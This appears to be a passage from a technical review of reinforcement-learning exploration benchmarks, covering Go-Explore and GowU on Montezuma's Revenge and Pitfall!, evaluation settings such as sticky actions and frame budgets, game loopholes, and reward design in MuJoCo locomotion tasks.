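Never Give Up (2020) multiplied an episodic bonus by a global one based on RND, and trained a single network to follow a range of policies, some aimed mostly at points and others mostly at novelty. It scored above zero on Pitfall! without restoring saved states. Agent57, from the same year, added a controller that learns which of these policies to run at each stage of training. It beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set, but scores on Montezuma's Revenge hardly improved, and Agent57's successor, MEME, scored 9,429.

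Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, collected several of the published scores for comparison with their own method, GowU. The table puts them together with two results from 2018:

| Year | Method | Score | Restores saved states in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | RND | 8,152 | No |
| 2018 | Training from one human demonstration | 74,500 | Yes |
| 2018 | Go-Explore with knowledge of the game | over 400,000 | Yes |
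| 2021 | Go-Explore without it | 43,791 | Yes |
| 2022 | MEME | 9,429 | No |
| 2023 | BYOL-Hindsight | about 14,500 | No |
| 2026 | GowU | 196,312 | Yes |

BYOL-Hindsight bases its bonus on errors in predicting future observations, with a correction for randomness in the game. From 2018 to 2023, the methods in the table that never restored a state scored about 8,000 to 15,000. For a new bonus method, 12,000 is therefore a good score, although GowU scores sixteen times as much. These agents played under different game settings, which can change a score considerably.

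GowU measures novelty with RND's prediction error, so a better measure doesn't explain the gap between the two methods. They differ in how the agent uses novelty. RND trains a policy to seek it, while GowU uses it to decide which saved state to continue from.

### How Go-Explore works

Go-Explore can't store every screen separately in its archive, so it groups similar states into *cells*. The version that uses knowledge of the game defines a cell in Montezuma's Revenge by the level, the room, the keys the player holds, and the player's position in blocks of 8 by 16 (*TopoExplore*, 2026). It reads these facts from the console's memory. The version without such knowledge shrinks the screen to a small, coarse picture and treats identical pictures as one cell.

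In each round, the search chooses a cell from its archive, favoring promising ones, then restores the cell's saved state and takes random actions from there. It saves a state for every new cell the agent enters. If the agent enters a cell already in the archive, the search replaces that cell's saved state when the new route has a higher score, or the same score in fewer steps.

Knowledge of the game also affects the choice of cell. In the settings that *TopoExplore* took from Go-Explore, a cell's weight falls by a factor of ten for each level it lies behind the furthest level reached. A cell gains weight when one of its neighbours is missing from the archive: 0.3 for a horizontal neighbour, 0.1 for a vertical one and 10 for a cell at the same place with more keys. These weights direct the search towards keys, whose value an agent without this knowledge would have to discover.

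The search produces a route, which is a fixed list of actions. This list fails as soon as the game responds slightly differently, so Go-Explore trains a policy in a second phase. It starts the agent near the end of the route and lets it practise until it can finish from there. Then it repeatedly moves the starting point back until the agent can play from the beginning. This *backward algorithm* makes reward easy to find, because the agent needs to learn only a short new stretch at each stage. In OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), a human player supplied the route, and the algorithm produced the score of 74,500 in the table.

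Uber's *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* reported an average of over 400,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge and a best score of over two million. Its agents completed the game's three distinct levels and continued through nearly identical later ones, up to level 159. On Pitfall!, Go-Explore crossed 40 rooms and averaged over 21,000 points. A later version, which used no knowledge of the game, scored 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,945 on Pitfall!. Because the two versions' Montezuma's Revenge scores differ by a factor of nine, anyone comparing a method with Go-Explore has to state which version they use.

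### How GowU works

GowU, short for Go-With-Uncertainty, has no archive and no cells. Instead, it runs a population of copies of the game, which Mhammedi and Cohan call particles, and keeps moving them to the most promising state. The particles are divided into groups, four of them in the Atari experiments. Each group goes through the following cycle:

1. Every particle picks a random action and holds it for between 3 and 20 steps. At each step there is a 20% chance that it plays another random action instead. It stops early if it earns a reward.
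2. A particle that loses a life counts as dead. Each survivor saves its new state, along with a link to the state it came from.
3. GowU picks a winner, the surviving particle with the highest score. If several are tied, the winner is the one whose state has the largest RND error, which means the least familiar one.
4. Dead particles restart from the winner's state, while the other survivors carry on from where they are.
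5. If all the particles in the group have died, each one goes back along its links to an earlier state, at most 20 saves before, and tries again.
6. After several rounds, the whole group moves to the winner's state. A group whose best score is below the best score of any group restarts from the overall leader.

Suppose a group has four particles. One has 400 points and is in a familiar room, another has 400 points and is in a new room, a third has 100 points, and the fourth has just died. The particle in the new room wins, and the dead one restarts from the winner's state. The particle with 100 points continues until the end of the cycle, which keeps some variety in the group, and then moves to the winner's state too.

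Novelty only breaks ties, but rewards in these games are so rare that ties are normal. When Mhammedi and Cohan removed the RND error from how the winner was chosen, exploration on Montezuma's Revenge failed. The number of groups mattered less. With the total number of particles fixed, two and four groups did about equally well, one group did worst, and eight did worse than four because each group had too few particles.

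Because it puts score first, the method assumes that an agent can still make progress from any state where it isn't already certain to die. A game in which an early reward cuts the player off from a larger one would break this assumption, because every particle would end up where it could no longer reach the larger reward.

The second phase again uses the backward algorithm. Each policy trains on ten routes from ten separate searches, and Mhammedi and Cohan trained ten sets of policies per game, with five seeds each:

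| Game | Average score of the routes | Average policy score | Worst run | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 98,249 | 196,312 | 130,501 | 263,111 |
| Pitfall! | 54,440 | 101,972 | 97,090 | 105,589 |
| Venture | 5,012 | 6,436 | 4,743 | 9,357 |

These are the best scores so far on all three games among agents without built-in knowledge of the game. In the same comparison, the highest earlier scores were about 16,200 on Pitfall! (BYOL-Hindsight) and 2,583 on Venture (MEME), so even GowU's worst runs scored well above them. On Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore with knowledge of the game still scores higher. The policies can outscore their own routes because training rewards points rather than imitation, so an agent can find a better way through or keep playing after the route ends.

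GowU makes some game-specific choices. In Pitfall!, a particle also dies when it receives any penalty, and the search runs with the game's timer off. One search takes 400 million frames on Montezuma's Revenge and 600 million on the other two games, so the ten routes behind each policy take 4 to 6 billion frames. Training the policy takes far more than the search. Wayfarer used 200 million frames in all, but neither it nor the agents Lintunen and Machado compared it with got a positive score on Pitfall!.

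### Human-normalised scores

Raw scores can't be averaged across games, because a point in Freeway is a whole crossing and a point in Private Eye is next to nothing. Researchers therefore convert them to a *human-normalised score*, which is 0 for random play and 1 (or 100%) for the human reference score:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}.$$

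On Montezuma's Revenge, random play scores 0 and the human reference is 4,753. GowU's policy therefore gets

$$\frac{196{,}312 - 0}{4{,}753 - 0} \approx 41.3,$$

or 4,130%. By the same formula it gets about 540% on Venture. An agent that reaches 32 on Freeway gets 108%.

These percentages don't measure how much of a game the agent has explored. After the third level of Montezuma's Revenge the rooms repeat with small changes, so an agent that survives longer can double its score without finding anything new. Agents can also score above the human reference, and OpenAI's agent scored nearly sixteen times as much after learning from one person's game.

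The random score matters most when an agent does badly. In the reference scores that most papers use, random play gets −229 on Pitfall! and 1,236 on Solaris. An agent that stands still in Pitfall! and scores 0 therefore gets

$$\frac{0 - (-229)}{6{,}464 - (-229)} \approx 3.4\%,$$

which looks like a small success. Sasso and colleagues list Solaris among the games where the language model GPT-4o showed strong exploration, because its 600 points were close to what Rainbow had after 250,000 steps. But both scores are below random play, and GPT-4o's human-normalised score is about −6%.

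A few very high scores can dominate an agent's mean score across games. In Lintunen and Machado's comparison, the agent DreamerV3 had an advantage in the mean partly because of an exceptional score on Beam Rider, a shooting game. The median can hide failures, because with 57 games it is the 29th score from the top, and an agent can fail on all seven hard games and still have a good median. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) had a coding agent write programs to play all 57 standard games. The median human-normalised score was 0.83, but the best result on Montezuma's Revenge was 400 points, or 0.08 on the same scale. For claims about exploration, scores on individual hard games are more useful than either average.

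### Agents that already know something about the games

The agents in the score history learn what a key is by trial and error, if at all. Large language models, and vision-language models, which also take images, have been trained on text about keys, ladders and probably the games themselves. Sasso and colleagues tested how much this helps them play the seven hard games. They showed GPT-4o four recent frames and a list of actions, and asked which action to take to beat the game, without giving it the rules or any training on the games.

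GPT-4o scored 21 on Freeway, where it recognised that the chicken had to go up, and 500 on Gravitar. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, −158 on Pitfall! and −1,000 on Private Eye. In Venture it couldn't find its own character, a small pink square. On Montezuma's Revenge it correctly said that it should get the key, but it mistimed its movements and never reached the key. Since this was a failure of control, its score on that game is little evidence of either good or bad exploration.

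Newer models have mostly been tested on other games. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) compared models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 20 games, in 30-second windows. It excluded games whose scoring a person couldn't work out from a short clip, so it includes only one of the seven hard games, Freeway. The models also received instructions for each game.

Reinforcement learning agents trained on a single game were available for 16 of the games and came first in 14 of them. The models most often failed by misjudging how objects move. Failures of exploration were rare, as one would expect when the prompt explains the goal and points are easy to find. The benchmark tests perception and control, so a high rank would not mean that a model could find the treasure in Pitfall!.

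Weng's coding agent, which used GPT-5.4, avoided the problem of timing by writing a program. It could run the game and revise the program, but was told not to read the game's code. The program scored 400 points on Montezuma's Revenge with a fixed sequence of 86 longer moves that hardly responded to the screen. Weng turned off random repetition of actions, so the same sequence worked every time. The agent found one route through the first door, but the result does not show that it had a policy for playing the game.

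Researchers can also supply knowledge by hand. In *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent plans with five facts the researchers defined: whether the player is at each of three ladders or at the right-hand door, and whether it has the key. The experiment covers only the first room, where the maximum score is 400 points. The room is hard for RND largely because RND has to discover that these places and the key matter.

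A score from such an agent should be reported with what the agent knew beforehand, such as the rules, the names of objects, useful locations, or a route from a demonstration. It is harder to establish what a language model remembers from its training data, but one possible check is to change the game. *JAXtari* (2026), a version of ALE that researchers can modify, has options for Montezuma's Revenge that make the snakes move, the spiders jump or the skulls roll. If an agent does well on the original and fails when the snakes move, it was probably relying on a memorised route. Other options remove the enemies and the damage from falls, and an agent that still can't find the key with those switched on has a problem with exploration.

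## Atari: settings and loopholes that change the score

OpenAI's agent scored 74,500 on Montezuma's Revenge after learning from one game played by a person. The same trained agent averaged about 10,000 when the emulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new one. Other Atari settings that seem just as minor can also change a score severalfold. Montezuma's Revenge also has loopholes that give points without any exploration.

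### Determinism and sticky actions

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, so each game in the emulator starts in the same state and the same actions always lead to the same result. An agent can therefore score well by memorising a list of actions. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues measured how well this works, using an algorithm called the Brute. It stores the action sequences it has tried in a tree, replays the best one, and occasionally takes a random action to look for something better. It learns nothing that would help if the game responded slightly differently.

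Their remedy was *sticky actions*. At every frame, the emulator repeats its previous action with probability $\varsigma$, usually 0.25, and otherwise carries out the agent's chosen action $a$:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1 - \varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma. \end{cases}$$

The average scores after 50 million frames were:

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | DQN | DQN, sticky actions |
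|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute beat DQN on two of the five games. With sticky actions, it lost to DQN on all five, while DQN's scores hardly changed. Across 60 games, DQN and a simpler learning algorithm did worse with sticky actions on only three, none of which is a hard exploration game.

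When an agent repeats each action for four frames, sticky actions make the emulator continue the previous action with probability $\varsigma$ at each frame until the new one takes effect. The new action therefore starts $k$ frames late with probability $\varsigma^k(1-\varsigma)$. (The sticky-actions paper prints this formula with $\varsigma$ and $1-\varsigma$ swapped.) With $\varsigma = 0.25$, the average delay is a third of a frame, and the new action misses all four frames only 0.4% of the time. Even so, a memorised action sequence with 20 changes of action runs exactly as planned in only $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, of games. If a program makes the random draw once per decision instead, the new action misses all four frames a quarter of the time, which is a much harsher test. A paper that reports sticky actions should therefore state whether the draw was made per frame or per decision.

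Many papers instead start each game with up to 30 *no-ops*, actions that do nothing but let time pass. This gives about 30 different starting points, after which the game is as predictable as before. In Freeway, no-ops have no effect. No-ops are a weak test of memorisation, since OpenAI's agent still scored at least the human demonstration's 71,500 points in most of its games with them.

Agent57 scored 18,756 on Pitfall! with no-ops, while its successor MEME scored 7,821 with sticky actions. The two agents also trained for very different lengths of time, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the gap comes from the evaluation setting, the training time or how well each agent explores.

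### Time limits and lost lives

Once an agent can survive indefinitely, its score mostly depends on how long the experimenter lets it play. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) used the default limit in OpenAI Gym, a common interface to the games. The limit is 400,000 frames, or a little under two hours of play. Within it, the final version of Go-Explore with knowledge of the game averaged 1,731,645 points on Montezuma's Revenge. Without the limit, one agent often passed 40 million points in about 58 hours. It scored at a similar rate per frame, so the higher total came from the extra time, not from better exploration.

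Experimenters also choose whether an episode ends when the agent loses a life or only when the game is over. The original DQN experiments ended training episodes at each lost life, which can teach an agent to avoid dying. Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game is over, because the number of lives is game-specific information and ending at each lost life does not reliably help.

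Whether an episode ends at the first lost life matters for exploration because dying can be useful. In Montezuma's Revenge, losing a life returns the character to where it entered the room. Ecoffet and colleagues built a version of Go-Explore that returns to earlier places by following a trained policy instead of restoring saved states. This agent learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to an entrance faster. It often reached the end of the level on its last life, when a bug in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) stopped it from moving on to the next level, so they ended its episodes at the first death.

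The earlier paper *Go-Explore* (2019) gives a different reason for ending episodes at a lost life in Montezuma's Revenge. The program tracked the player's room from the screen, and it could wrongly record the jump back to the entrance after a death as a move to another room. In Pitfall!, the paper's other main game, the program could track rooms despite deaths, so episodes continued after a lost life.

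### Rewards and actions

DQN and many later agents train on clipped rewards, which count every gain as 1 and every loss as −1. Clipping lets researchers use the same learning settings for games with very different scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, it gives the 100-point key the same reward as the 300-point door. In Pitfall!, it makes the penalty for running into a log as large as the reward for finding a treasure. An agent that has to take several small penalties on the way to a treasure may then learn to stay where it is.

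Ecoffet and colleagues used scaling instead when they trained Go-Explore's policies. They multiplied every reward in a game by

$$m = \frac{10}{\mu_V},$$

where $\mu_V$ is the average size of the discounted return along the routes that the search had found. Large rewards stay larger than small ones, and the typical return is about 10 in every game. This works only because the search has already found rewards, which an agent starting from nothing has not.

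Clipping also changes how much an exploration bonus counts. If researchers tune the bonus weight $\beta$ for rewards of 1, a raw reward of 1,000 would make the bonus negligible. Two bonus methods are therefore comparable only if both train on rewards of the same size.

An agent can also be given either all 18 joystick actions or a reduced set that leaves out those the game doesn't need. If a route requires ten particular actions in a row, and no other action has the same effect, random play is $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, times as likely to find the route with nine actions as with 18. The advantage disappears if the omitted actions were only duplicates, for instance because the fire button does nothing at that point. Using the reduced set gives the agent a little knowledge about the game, which helps most when it explores by acting at random.

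### Frame budgets and the choice of checkpoint

Training budgets should be in frames, not episodes, because a better agent survives longer and so gets more experience per episode. Machado and colleagues also recommend counting the frames that pass while the agent repeats an action, so that agents that choose actions at different rates get the same amount of game time.

The number of frames used in published results varies by a factor of a thousand. Ali Taïga and colleagues point out that, on Montezuma's Revenge, pseudo-counts used 100 million frames and RND used 1.97 billion. OpenAI's agent trained for about 50 billion frames and Agent57 for 100 billion. Without game-specific knowledge, Go-Explore used 30 billion frames on most games, with 2 billion for each of ten searches and 10 billion for policy training.

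The reported score also depends on when researchers measure it. Many papers save copies of the agent during training (*checkpoints*) and report the score of the best one. That score is biased upwards because the highest of many noisy averages is partly due to luck. Ecoffet and colleagues corrected for this by testing the chosen checkpoint again on 1,000 new episodes. Retesting one checkpoint still doesn't show whether learning was unstable, with the agent scoring well for a while and then collapsing.

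Machado and colleagues prefer the average score over the last 100 training episodes, measured at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. This works for agents that earn points while they learn, but the search in Go-Explore and GowU produces no policy to score, so those methods need a separate test at the end.

### State resets and knowledge of the game

Sticky actions are a weaker test when an agent can reset to saved states during its search. They can delay a jump, but the agent can retry from the saved state and keep the attempt that worked, so it needs luck only once at each obstacle.

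Ecoffet and colleagues use the example of a robot crossing a busy road to explain the danger. The robot could take a bridge some distance away, but a search with resets may find a lucky path between the cars by saving its progress at each lane. This path is shorter, so it replaces the one over the bridge, even though no policy could follow it reliably in different traffic. They did not find this a major problem in Atari, but the final test should still use a policy that starts from the beginning of the game, with sticky actions on.

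Their results also give a rough idea of how much resets are worth. In the first two versions below, Go-Explore knew the player's room, position and, in Montezuma's Revenge, keys and level:

| Version of Go-Explore | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and resets | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Knowledge, no resets | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Resets, no knowledge | 43,791 | 6,954 |

Removing resets reduced the score by a factor of 18 on Montezuma's Revenge and 5 on Pitfall!. Removing hand-coded knowledge reduced it by factors of 40 and 15. These comparisons are rough because the version without resets also used a different training algorithm and fewer frames, and its scores were still rising. But hand-coded knowledge probably matters at least as much as resets, and papers mention it less prominently.

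Such knowledge can come from the screen as well as from the console's memory. Ecoffet and colleagues wrote small programs for each game that extracted the room, position and keys from the screen. An agent that "uses only pixels" may therefore still use knowledge of the game.

### Loopholes in Montezuma's Revenge

To finish the first level in the usual way, a player collects at least three of its four keys and saves two of them for doors near the end. Lintunen and Machado calculate that this requires visiting at least 15 of the 24 rooms. The level ends in a treasure room, and leaving that room starts the next level. A high score normally means that the agent has finished the level this way at least once, but an agent can also gain points in three ways without exploring further.

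An agent can stay in the treasure room and collect 1,000-point rewards indefinitely by repeating a particular sequence of actions, never reaching the next level. Mhammedi and Cohan, who call this exploit well known, discard any test game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points.

This filter stops the endless loop but still allows up to 29 such rewards, or 29,000 points, which is 15% of GowU's average score. Discarding games also affects the average. If an agent fell into the loop in half its games, the reported score would be the average of only the other half. A paper that uses such a filter should report how many games it removed.

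In Montezuma's Revenge, the key in the first room comes back after enough time has passed. OpenAI's researchers learned this when their agent took the key a second time, about four and a half minutes into its game, and then followed a different route from the human demonstration. Some of GowU's highest-scoring policies walk back and forth between the first room and the one next to it until the key returns, which sometimes lets them finish a level faster than if they fetched keys from distant rooms.

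Mhammedi and Cohan regard this as a feature of the game, since some levels require the first room's key more than once. That is a fair reason not to penalise the agent, but it may then complete a level without finding all the rooms it would otherwise need, so its score is weaker evidence of exploration.

**The middle-room bug.** Mhammedi and Cohan reported this bug in 2026. Each level has a middle room with a torch and a rolling skull. If the agent jumps left from the rope on the right and hits the skull's platform while carrying a key, it loses the key and receives a reward, as if it had opened a door. The agent can go back to the first room, wait for the key to reappear, and do it again.

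The bug is especially harmful to GowU because the search copies the particle with the highest score, and a particle that repeats the bug eventually outscores those looking for new rooms. To prevent this, Mhammedi and Cohan's program checks the screen whenever a particle earns points. It compares a 20 × 20 pixel square with stored pictures of the middle room, then looks for sudden movement near the rope in the last four frames. If it finds both a match and sudden movement, it treats the particle as dead.

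All three loopholes raise the score without adding rooms, so counting rooms would expose them. Bellemare and colleagues counted rooms in 2016 by reading the room number from the console's memory. After 50 million frames, their agent with a pseudo-count bonus had visited 15 rooms, and the same agent without a bonus had visited two. The agents did not see the room number, so the measurement did not help them.

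Very high scores can trigger another ALE bug. The game's counter returns to zero at one million points, and ALE then gives the agent a reward of minus one million. Ecoffet and colleagues had to correct this before their agents could learn to go past that score. GowU's scores are well below one million, so the bug doesn't affect them.

### Auditing GowU's comparison

Mhammedi and Cohan compare GowU's 196,312 points on Montezuma's Revenge with 43,791 for Go-Explore without knowledge and about 8,000 to 15,000 for three bonus methods: RND, MEME and BYOL-Hindsight. They took these scores from the original papers, reading BYOL-Hindsight's off a graph, and did not rerun the agents. The agents therefore differ in much more than how they explore:

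| Condition | GowU | Go-Explore without knowledge | RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game during search | Sticky actions | Deterministic | Sticky actions, no separate search |
| State resets | In search and policy training | In search and policy training | None |
| Search behind each policy | 4–6 billion frames | 20 billion frames | None |
| Policy training | 15–20 billion frames | 10 billion frames | 1.97 billion frames |
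| Final test | Sticky actions | Sticky actions and no-ops | Sticky actions |

Only GowU could restore saved states, so comparing it with RND, MEME and BYOL-Hindsight cannot show whether its search explores better than an agent trained with an exploration bonus. GowU also used about ten times as many frames as RND. The extra frames probably matter less, since Ali Taïga and colleagues found that bonus methods gained little from longer training. A bonus method that could also start episodes from saved states would be a better baseline.

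Mhammedi and Cohan say GowU explores an order of magnitude more efficiently than standard bonus methods. They compare the frames used in one GowU search with the frames a bonus method needs to train an agent that can play. GowU needs ten searches plus policy training to produce such an agent, a total of 19 to 26 billion frames.

Go-Explore without domain knowledge is a much closer match for GowU. Both methods use resets, a separate search and a similar total budget, but GowU's policies scored 4.5 times as much on Montezuma's Revenge. Go-Explore also had an easier search, because its game was deterministic while GowU's had sticky actions. Even so, Go-Explore's routes averaged 24,758 points after 2 billion frames, and GowU's averaged 98,249 after 400 million. For Pitfall!, Mhammedi and Cohan list the score of Go-Explore's routes (6,945) instead of its policies (6,954), a negligible difference.

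Some of GowU's other settings favor it over Go-Explore:

- In Pitfall!, the search ran without the game's 20-minute timer. Mhammedi and Cohan wrote 19:59 into the console's memory at every step, because both 20:00 and 0:00 caused side effects. The routes' average of 54,440 points therefore comes from an easier game than the one Go-Explore searched.
- A particle died if it lost a life or, in Pitfall!, any points. Go-Explore's search continued until the agent had lost all its lives.
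- The search on Montezuma's Revenge excluded the middle-room bug. Go-Explore had no such filter, since nobody had yet reported the bug.
- Several search settings differed by game. After a whole group died, for example, its particles went back at most three saves in Montezuma's Revenge, but up to 12 in Venture.

Mhammedi and Cohan argue that their signals are simple to extract and far less elaborate than the reward design that robot tasks often need. Only the search uses these extra signals. The policies train on the game's own rewards, and the final test uses sticky actions with the Pitfall! timer on. This is a good defence of the final scores, because a policy that averages 101,972 points on Pitfall! under those conditions can play the game, however its routes were found.

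GowU uses a program that recognises one room of Montezuma's Revenge from stored pictures, which weakens the claim that it uses no domain-specific knowledge. The program never tells the agent where to go, but without it the search could stay in one level collecting the same reward. GowU was still given far less information about the game than the version of Go-Explore that received the room and position, and on Pitfall! it scored almost as much (101,972 against 102,571).

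The policies could also have learned the middle-room bug after the search. Mhammedi and Cohan describe filtering out that bug only during the search, and their final test excludes only the treasure-room loop. The number of rooms visited in the test games would show whether this happened, and how much of the difference between the worst run (130,501) and the best (263,111) came from waiting for the key.

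There is good evidence that GowU finds better routes than the version of Go-Explore without domain knowledge, because the gap is large on all three games and Go-Explore was tested under easier settings on Montezuma's Revenge and Venture. Measuring how much of the gap comes from the search itself would require running Go-Explore with sticky actions and the same death rules and filter as GowU.

### A configuration to report

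The settings below build on Machado and colleagues' recommendations. Ali Taïga and colleagues followed many of those recommendations when they compared exploration bonuses on one agent, using sticky actions, 200 million frames and five seeds.

| Setting | Recommended choice |
|---|---|
| Randomness | Sticky actions with probability 0.25 at every frame, in search, training and testing |
| Actions | All 18, with each choice repeated for four frames |
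| End of episode | Game over, or a time limit in frames that is the same for every agent |
| Training reward | The same clipping or scaling for every agent; final scores in the game's own points |
| Budget | 200 million frames, with scores at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million |
| Final score | Average of the last 100 training episodes, or a chosen checkpoint tested on new episodes |
| State resets | None; if the method needs them, a separate comparison with other methods that use them |
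| Knowledge of the game | A list of all game-specific rules, memory access and settings, including those used only in search |
| Loopholes | The filter, the number of games it removed, and scores with and without it |
| Exploration | Rooms visited on each level, next to the score |

Methods with a separate search usually need more than 200 million frames. Their papers should report one total frame count that includes the policy's training and every search behind it. If a published baseline differs in randomness, resets or knowledge of the game, it is safest to rerun it under the new settings. If that takes too much compute, the table can still include the baseline's published score, with those differences listed in columns beside it.

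## MuJoCo: choosing robot tasks that need exploration

An Atari game comes with its own rules and score, but MuJoCo only simulates physics, so whoever builds a task on it chooses the robot, the reward and the rule that ends an episode. An agent "tested on MuJoCo" may have controlled a robot that earns reward for every centimetre it moves forwards, or a robot hand that earns nothing until it has opened a door. The most widely used tasks have dense reward, so high scores on them are weak evidence that an agent can find a rare reward.

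### One engine, many suites

MuJoCo stands for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact, because the engine also computes what happens when a jointed body touches the ground or an object. According to Google DeepMind's *Overview*, the company Roboti developed MuJoCo, and DeepMind acquired the engine in October 2021 and released its source code in May 2022.

Most researchers take their tasks from an existing suite. The best known is the set of locomotion tasks in Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI Gym. *Gymnasium* (2024) presents the library as a standard interface between environments and training algorithms. The robots in its locomotion tasks include the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the four-legged Ant, and Humanoid. The DeepMind Control Suite has its own versions of some of these robots. Gymnasium-Robotics, a separate package, has tasks with mazes, a robot arm and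 a robot hand, often with sparse rewards. Scores from different suites aren't comparable, even when the robots have the same name.

The MuJoCo robot models in Gymnasium date from around 2012. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, writes in *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* that current algorithms such as TD3 and SAC can solve even the most complex tasks that use these models. Both algorithms explore only by varying their actions at random, so the tasks leave little room for a better exploration method to show an improvement.

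### What Hopper's reward pays for

Hopper consists of a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, and it moves in a flat vertical plane. At each step, the agent sets the torque on three joints, each between −1 and 1. With the default weights in the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the reward is

$$r_t = \underbrace{1}_{\text{staying upright}} + \underbrace{\frac{x_{t+1} - x_t}{0.008}}_{\text{forward speed}} - \underbrace{0.001\,\lVert a_t \rVert^2}_{\text{control cost}},$$

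where $x_t$ is the torso's horizontal position in metres and 0.008 is the length of a step in seconds. The episode ends if the torso drops to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), and otherwise after 1,000 steps, which is eight seconds.

An agent that stands still for the whole episode earns between 997 and 1,000 points. It gets 1,000 for staying upright and nothing for speed. The control cost subtracts at most 3 points, because with only three torques it can't exceed 0.003 per step.

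The speed term gives 125 points per metre travelled. Gymnasium's reward threshold for Hopper is 3,800, and reaching it takes about 2,800 points from movement, or 22.4 metres in eight seconds. A published score of 1,000 may come from a robot that never left its starting position.

Standing still is also hard to improve on gradually. An agent that moves at $v$ metres per second and falls after $T$ steps earns about $T(1+v)$, which beats standing still only if

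$$T > \frac{1000}{1+v}.$$

At one metre per second, the robot has to stay up for 500 steps to earn as much as it would by standing still. If it falls after 125 steps in its early attempts at hopping, it earns 250 points, a quarter of what it earns by standing still. Discounting reduces this problem. With $\gamma = 0.99$, standing still is worth about 100 from the start of the episode, and hopping at the same speed overtakes it after 69 steps. An algorithm that compares undiscounted totals is therefore more likely to get stuck standing still.

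*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) presents augmented random search, which makes random changes to the weights of a linear policy, runs the changed policies for whole episodes and moves the weights towards those that scored better. The bonus for staying upright led the method to policies that stood still for a thousand steps, so the researchers subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for the final evaluation. The best version of the method then needed an average of 1,973 episodes to reach 3,120 points on Hopper, compared with 10,000 for TRPO, a standard algorithm that trains a neural network. These averages come from only three seeds, with settings chosen to minimise the number of episodes. Still, once the bonus was removed, the method could train a linear policy to do the task without measuring novelty.

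Humanoid gives the agent 5 points per step for staying upright, so standing still scores nearly 5,000. Earlier papers counted the episodes an agent needed to reach 2,500 or 5,280 points. The 2018 paper rejects both thresholds as measures of locomotion and uses 6,000 instead, because standing still passes the lower one and a robot that falls forwards at the very end can score more than 5,000. *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) had the same problem on Humanoid and also removed the bonus for staying upright during training.

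Removing the bonus isn't always right, though. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a two-legged walker in another physics engine, PyBullet, with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, and tested every policy without the bonus. A bonus of 1 worked best by a clear margin. With no bonus the robot learned to fall forwards, and with a bonus of 5 it learned to stand still. Whoever sets the bonus's default weight has therefore solved part of the exploration problem for the agent.

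The remaining problem on Hopper is escaping poor ways of moving. In *Novel Policy Seeking with Constrained Optimization* (2020), agents trained with PPO tended to reach the same local optimum. Later agents avoided it when a constraint forced each new policy to behave differently from the earlier ones. *CAE* (Li, 2025) uses MuJoCo to test exploration with dense rewards, and other platforms to test it with sparse rewards or none.

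### Making locomotion sparse

The simplest way to make a locomotion task test exploration is to give no reward until the robot has travelled some distance. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) did this with HalfCheetah. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each step in which its body is more than five units ahead of the origin, and 0 otherwise. Each episode lasts 500 steps.

Random noise in the actions almost never gets the robot that far. Suppose the robot could cover the five units in 500 steps by moving 0.01 units forwards each time. If it moved the same distance per step but in a random direction, forwards or backwards, its typical distance from the start after $T$ steps would be

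$$0.01 \times \sqrt{T} = 0.01 \times \sqrt{500} \approx 0.22.$$

The reward would then be about 22 standard deviations away. A real cheetah moves less regularly, but Houthooft and colleagues saw the same pattern on MountainCar, a simpler task in which a car must get out of a valley. With Gaussian noise, the agent visited states in a compact ball around the centre.

VIME adds a bonus for learning about the environment's physics. The agent trains a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value, to predict the next state. It then receives

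$$r' = r + \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,q(\theta; \phi_{t+1}) \,\Vert\, q(\theta; \phi_t)\,\bigr],$$

where $q(\theta;\phi_t)$ is the distribution over the weights before the latest observation and $q(\theta;\phi_{t+1})$ the distribution after it. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two differ, so the bonus is large when an observation changes the model a lot. Over ten seeds on each of three sparse tasks, including HalfCheetah, VIME reached the goal in most cases. Noise alone almost never did, and a bonus based on plain prediction error also did badly.

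Houthooft and colleagues also tested VIME on tasks with dense reward. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, they found better exploration redundant because following the reward already leads to the best policy. On two other tasks, VIME helped weaker learning algorithms avoid settling on a poor solution.

Even a sparse locomotion task measures more than discovery. Since sparse HalfCheetah pays at every step beyond the line, an agent that has found the reward can keep improving by running faster. *Reward Prediction Error as an Exploration Objective in Deep RL* (2019) compares its method, QXplore, with published results for three others by the number of episodes each needed to reach a given mean reward:

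| Mean reward | QXplore | EMI | EX2 | VIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
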